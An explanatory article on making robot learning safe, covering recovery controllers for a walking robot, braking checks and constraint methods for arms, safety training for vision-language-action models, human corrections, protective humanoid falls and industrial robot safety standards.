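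The recovery policy took over if the robot's body was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm, leaned more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast. The learner lost a point for every step in which this happened. In simulation, the recovery policy gave back control only when a simplified physical model predicted that the learner would keep the robot safe for a set time. This prediction took too much computation on the real robot, so the recovery policy kept control for one second instead.

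| Task | Training data collected | Falls | Steps controlled by the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk using less energy | 45 min | 0 | from 20% to nearly 0% |
| "Catwalk", with the feet close together | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% in the first round |
| Balance on two legs | 28 min | 4 | from 82.5% to 67.5% |

The robot learned to walk with 34% less energy and to place its feet 41% closer together than in its normal gait. With Recovery RL, the robot also avoided falls on the catwalk in the first round, but the recovery policy was in control 75.6% of the time, so the learning policy got little practice. The other algorithms the team had compared in simulation could not collect ten runs on the real robot without a fall.

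These tests were short. If falls happen at a constant average rate, 45 minutes without one is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of one fall every 15 minutes. The two-legged balancing policy had also trained in simulation first. In the team's simulated experiments, about 7% of 13,600 training runs for this task ended in a fall, or nearly 1,000 falls.

The team engineered almost all of the protection on the real robot rather than having the robot learn it. They trained a neural network as a recovery policy, but a conventional controller tuned in simulation worked better on the hardware. They also adjusted the switching rule on the real robot while it made random movements, before the training in the table began. Yang (2022) notes in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* that they still tuned some of these settings by rule of thumb.

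### Arms that can always stop

Robot arms are easier to protect because engineers know their geometry precisely and an arm bolted to the floor can stop without falling over. Puze Liu, Davide Tateo and two colleagues developed ATACOM, a method that uses this geometry to build a set of safe actions (*Robot reinforcement learning*, AIhub, 2021). ATACOM treats the positions that satisfy all the limits as a surface, called the constraint manifold, and lets the learner choose only movements along it.

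If a robot's hand must stay exactly 1 metre from a fixed point, it has to stay on the surface of a sphere. Moving at a right angle to the line between the point and the hand keeps the distance constant, at least for an instant. A limit such as "at least 10 cm from the table" allows a whole region instead of a surface, but an extra variable s can turn it into an equation, such as distance = 10 cm + s².

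Real controllers act in steps, so the hand moves in a straight line during each step and leaves the sphere slightly. At 1 metre per second, one step of 0.1 seconds takes it about 5 mm off the surface, while ten steps of 0.01 seconds take it about 0.5 mm off in total. A correction term steers it back. In simulated air hockey, ATACOM learned quickly and kept violations small throughout training. However, ATACOM can't guarantee long-term safety if other things are moving. Its creators compare this to an animal that dodges each predator in turn but ends up surrounded.

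*Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2022) describes a predictive filter that keeps a braking plan ready. Every 0.1 seconds, a physics simulator runs the learner's next movement, followed by a braking movement, and checks both for collisions and overloaded motors. If it finds any, the robot instead carries out the braking movement from the previous step. The program also keeps each joint within its speed and acceleration limits by treating the learner's command as a point on a scale from the lowest to the highest permitted acceleration.

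The team tested this on a simulated humanoid, ARMAR-6, whose two arms had to reach as many targets as possible in eight seconds without hitting each other:

| Use of the braking check | Targets reached | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.6 | 64.8% |
| Only after training | 14.9 | 0% |
| During and after training | 16.1 | 0% |

An untrained robot making random movements collided in 75% of runs without the check and in none with it. Training with the check improved performance because the robot learned to avoid actions the check would reject. Changing how the program calculated rewards raised the score further, to 17.6.

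The method also worked on a real KUKA industrial arm. After training, the team turned a monitor so that it blocked a target, and the arm braked in time. But the simulator must know the position and shape of every obstacle, and the obstacles must stay still. The robot was meant to keep at least 1 cm from other objects, but a simulated version with four arms came within 2 mm of one. That version needed up to 12.9 seconds to calculate eight seconds of movement, so the full set of checks would have been too slow for a real four-armed robot.

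Braking does not always prevent a collision with a moving obstacle, which can hit a robot arm that has already stopped. In *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, Kiemel (2024) trained a backup policy to dodge moving obstacles and a network to estimate when to use it. Kiemel found that braking always prevents collisions with stationary obstacles and between the robot's own parts, but that the learned system only makes collisions with moving obstacles less frequent.

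### Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot's movements based on camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". Developers usually start with a large model trained on text and images, then train it further on robot data. Safety limits for such a robot are harder to write down, because a movement that is safe when the robot is holding a sponge may be dangerous when it is holding a knife.

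SafeVLA, an early safety method for vision-language-action models, trains them with limits on the total penalty for unsafe actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains that its developers also search for situations that provoke unsafe behaviour and use them in training. According to *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025), SafeVLA significantly reduced risky events in tests, particularly when instructions were ambiguous.

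*VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training is expensive and that it treats safety as a soft goal, which is the familiar criticism that budgets permit individual accidents. VLSA instead leaves the model unchanged and adds a layer that enforces explicit limits while the robot runs.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) builds reachability into training. A learned safety critic estimates whether the robot can still avoid breaking a limit. If it can, the model trains to complete its task, but when the robot is close to danger, the model trains to get away from it. Compared with SafeVLA, this cut the total safety cost by 57% on average across five benchmarks and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The critic learns from safety scores that another AI model assigns to images using written criteria, so nobody has to label each moment by hand. However, the critic won't learn that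 a hot pan is dangerous if the scoring model doesn't recognise that the pan is hot.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains the robot inside a video model, which predicts what the camera would show after each action and how likely a collision is. This is still training in simulation, but the simulator is learned. However, video contains little information about force, and Zhang and colleagues warn that models of this type still predict forces and tolerances poorly, partly because there are few recordings of failed or nearly failed contact to train them on.

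#### People who correct the robot

Developers have also returned to human teachers to improve VLAs on real robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) traces some of this work to SERL and HIL-SERL, two methods for reinforcement learning on physical robots. A person watches the robot practise and corrects it when it makes a mistake.

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that raised the success rate on four real tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. With human help, it learned more efficiently and reached as much as 100%. In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025), Jin, Wang and colleagues reached 100% on three tasks after 101 minutes of training on the robot. On longer jobs, the robot completed 12 operations in a row half the time. If failures are independent, each operation succeeds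 about 94% of the time, which is too unreliable for work where a failure breaks something.

People correct some parts of a robot's movement more precisely than others. When inserting a plug, for example, they might always lower the gripper to the same height but approach from slightly different sides. *BEE* (2026) trains a program to learn both the usual correction and how consistent it is. The robot must stay close to the person's choice where corrections agree, but can experiment where they vary. The average success rate over three real tasks and a simulated one was 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. People also had to step in least often with *BEE* on all three real tasks.

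These figures show how quickly the robots learned, but a success rate says nothing about how hard a robot hit things when it failed.

### Learning how to fall

A humanoid robot can't make itself safe by switching off, because it would fall over. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared different ways for the G1, a humanoid made by Unitree, to fall. Cutting the power to the joints produced the highest accelerations and joint forces, with several impacts above 400 newtons.

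Copying how people fall only partly solves the problem. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that people protect the head first and may sacrifice an arm, but a commercial robot has to stop work for repairs if any part breaks. Robots also lack soft tissue that absorbs a blow and heals. The researchers therefore rewarded simulated humanoids for limiting damage and let them find their own ways of falling.

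*SafeFall* (2025) combines such a policy with a neural network that predicts falls. The protective policy stays inactive until the network predicts an unavoidable fall, then takes control of the whole body. Tests on full-size humanoids included falls caused by a rope while the robot was running at 3 metres per second.

SafeFall waits until a fall is unavoidable, which prevents unnecessary falls but leaves less time to prepare for the impact. Acting earlier can lower the expected repair cost. Suppose an unprotected fall costs $5,000 in repairs and a protected one $1,000. If the robot can protect itself only by giving up its balance, it should do so once the chance of falling exceeds 20%.

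Padding is another way to protect a robot. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) fitted a humanoid with soft protectors and trained it to land on them. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable solution, but the robot succeeded when it learned by imitating example movements. It then fell repeatedly without structural damage. The team expects to need many more demonstrations before the method works in a wide range of situations.

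### Engineered limits and safety standards

The protections used on these machines differ in how much of them is learned:

| Robot | What triggers the protection | What the protection does |
|---|---|---|
| PR2 arm | Engineered: a rule based on recent mistakes | Engineered: limits torque |
| Walking A1 | Engineered: limits on height, tilt and speed | Engineered: a conventional controller restores balance |
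| KUKA arm, stationary obstacles | Engineered: a simulated braking test | Engineered: brakes |
| Arms among moving obstacles | Learned: a risk estimate | Learned: dodges |
| Falling humanoid (SafeFall) | Learned: a fall predictor | Learned: a protective fall |

Engineers wrote the protection themselves when they could describe a safe response in advance, such as braking. They used learning when the right response depended on a fast, complicated situation. The learned protections therefore cover the hardest cases and have the weakest guarantees.

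In the layered design that Zhang and colleagues describe for VLAs, the learned model chooses among tested skills and sets targets for position, force or stiffness. A conventional controller then drives the motors to meet those targets within fixed limits. One such limit is an "energy tank", which caps the energy that the robot can put into its movements. With 0.2 joules in the tank, a 3 kg arm that starts from rest and moves horizontally can't go faster than about 0.37 metres per second, whatever targets the learned model sets.

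Safety standards also rely heavily on engineered measures such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The new edition incorporated much of the guidance in ISO/TS 15066 on robots working alongside people.

An emergency stop that cuts the power makes a fixed arm safer, but it can make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed the button. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance.
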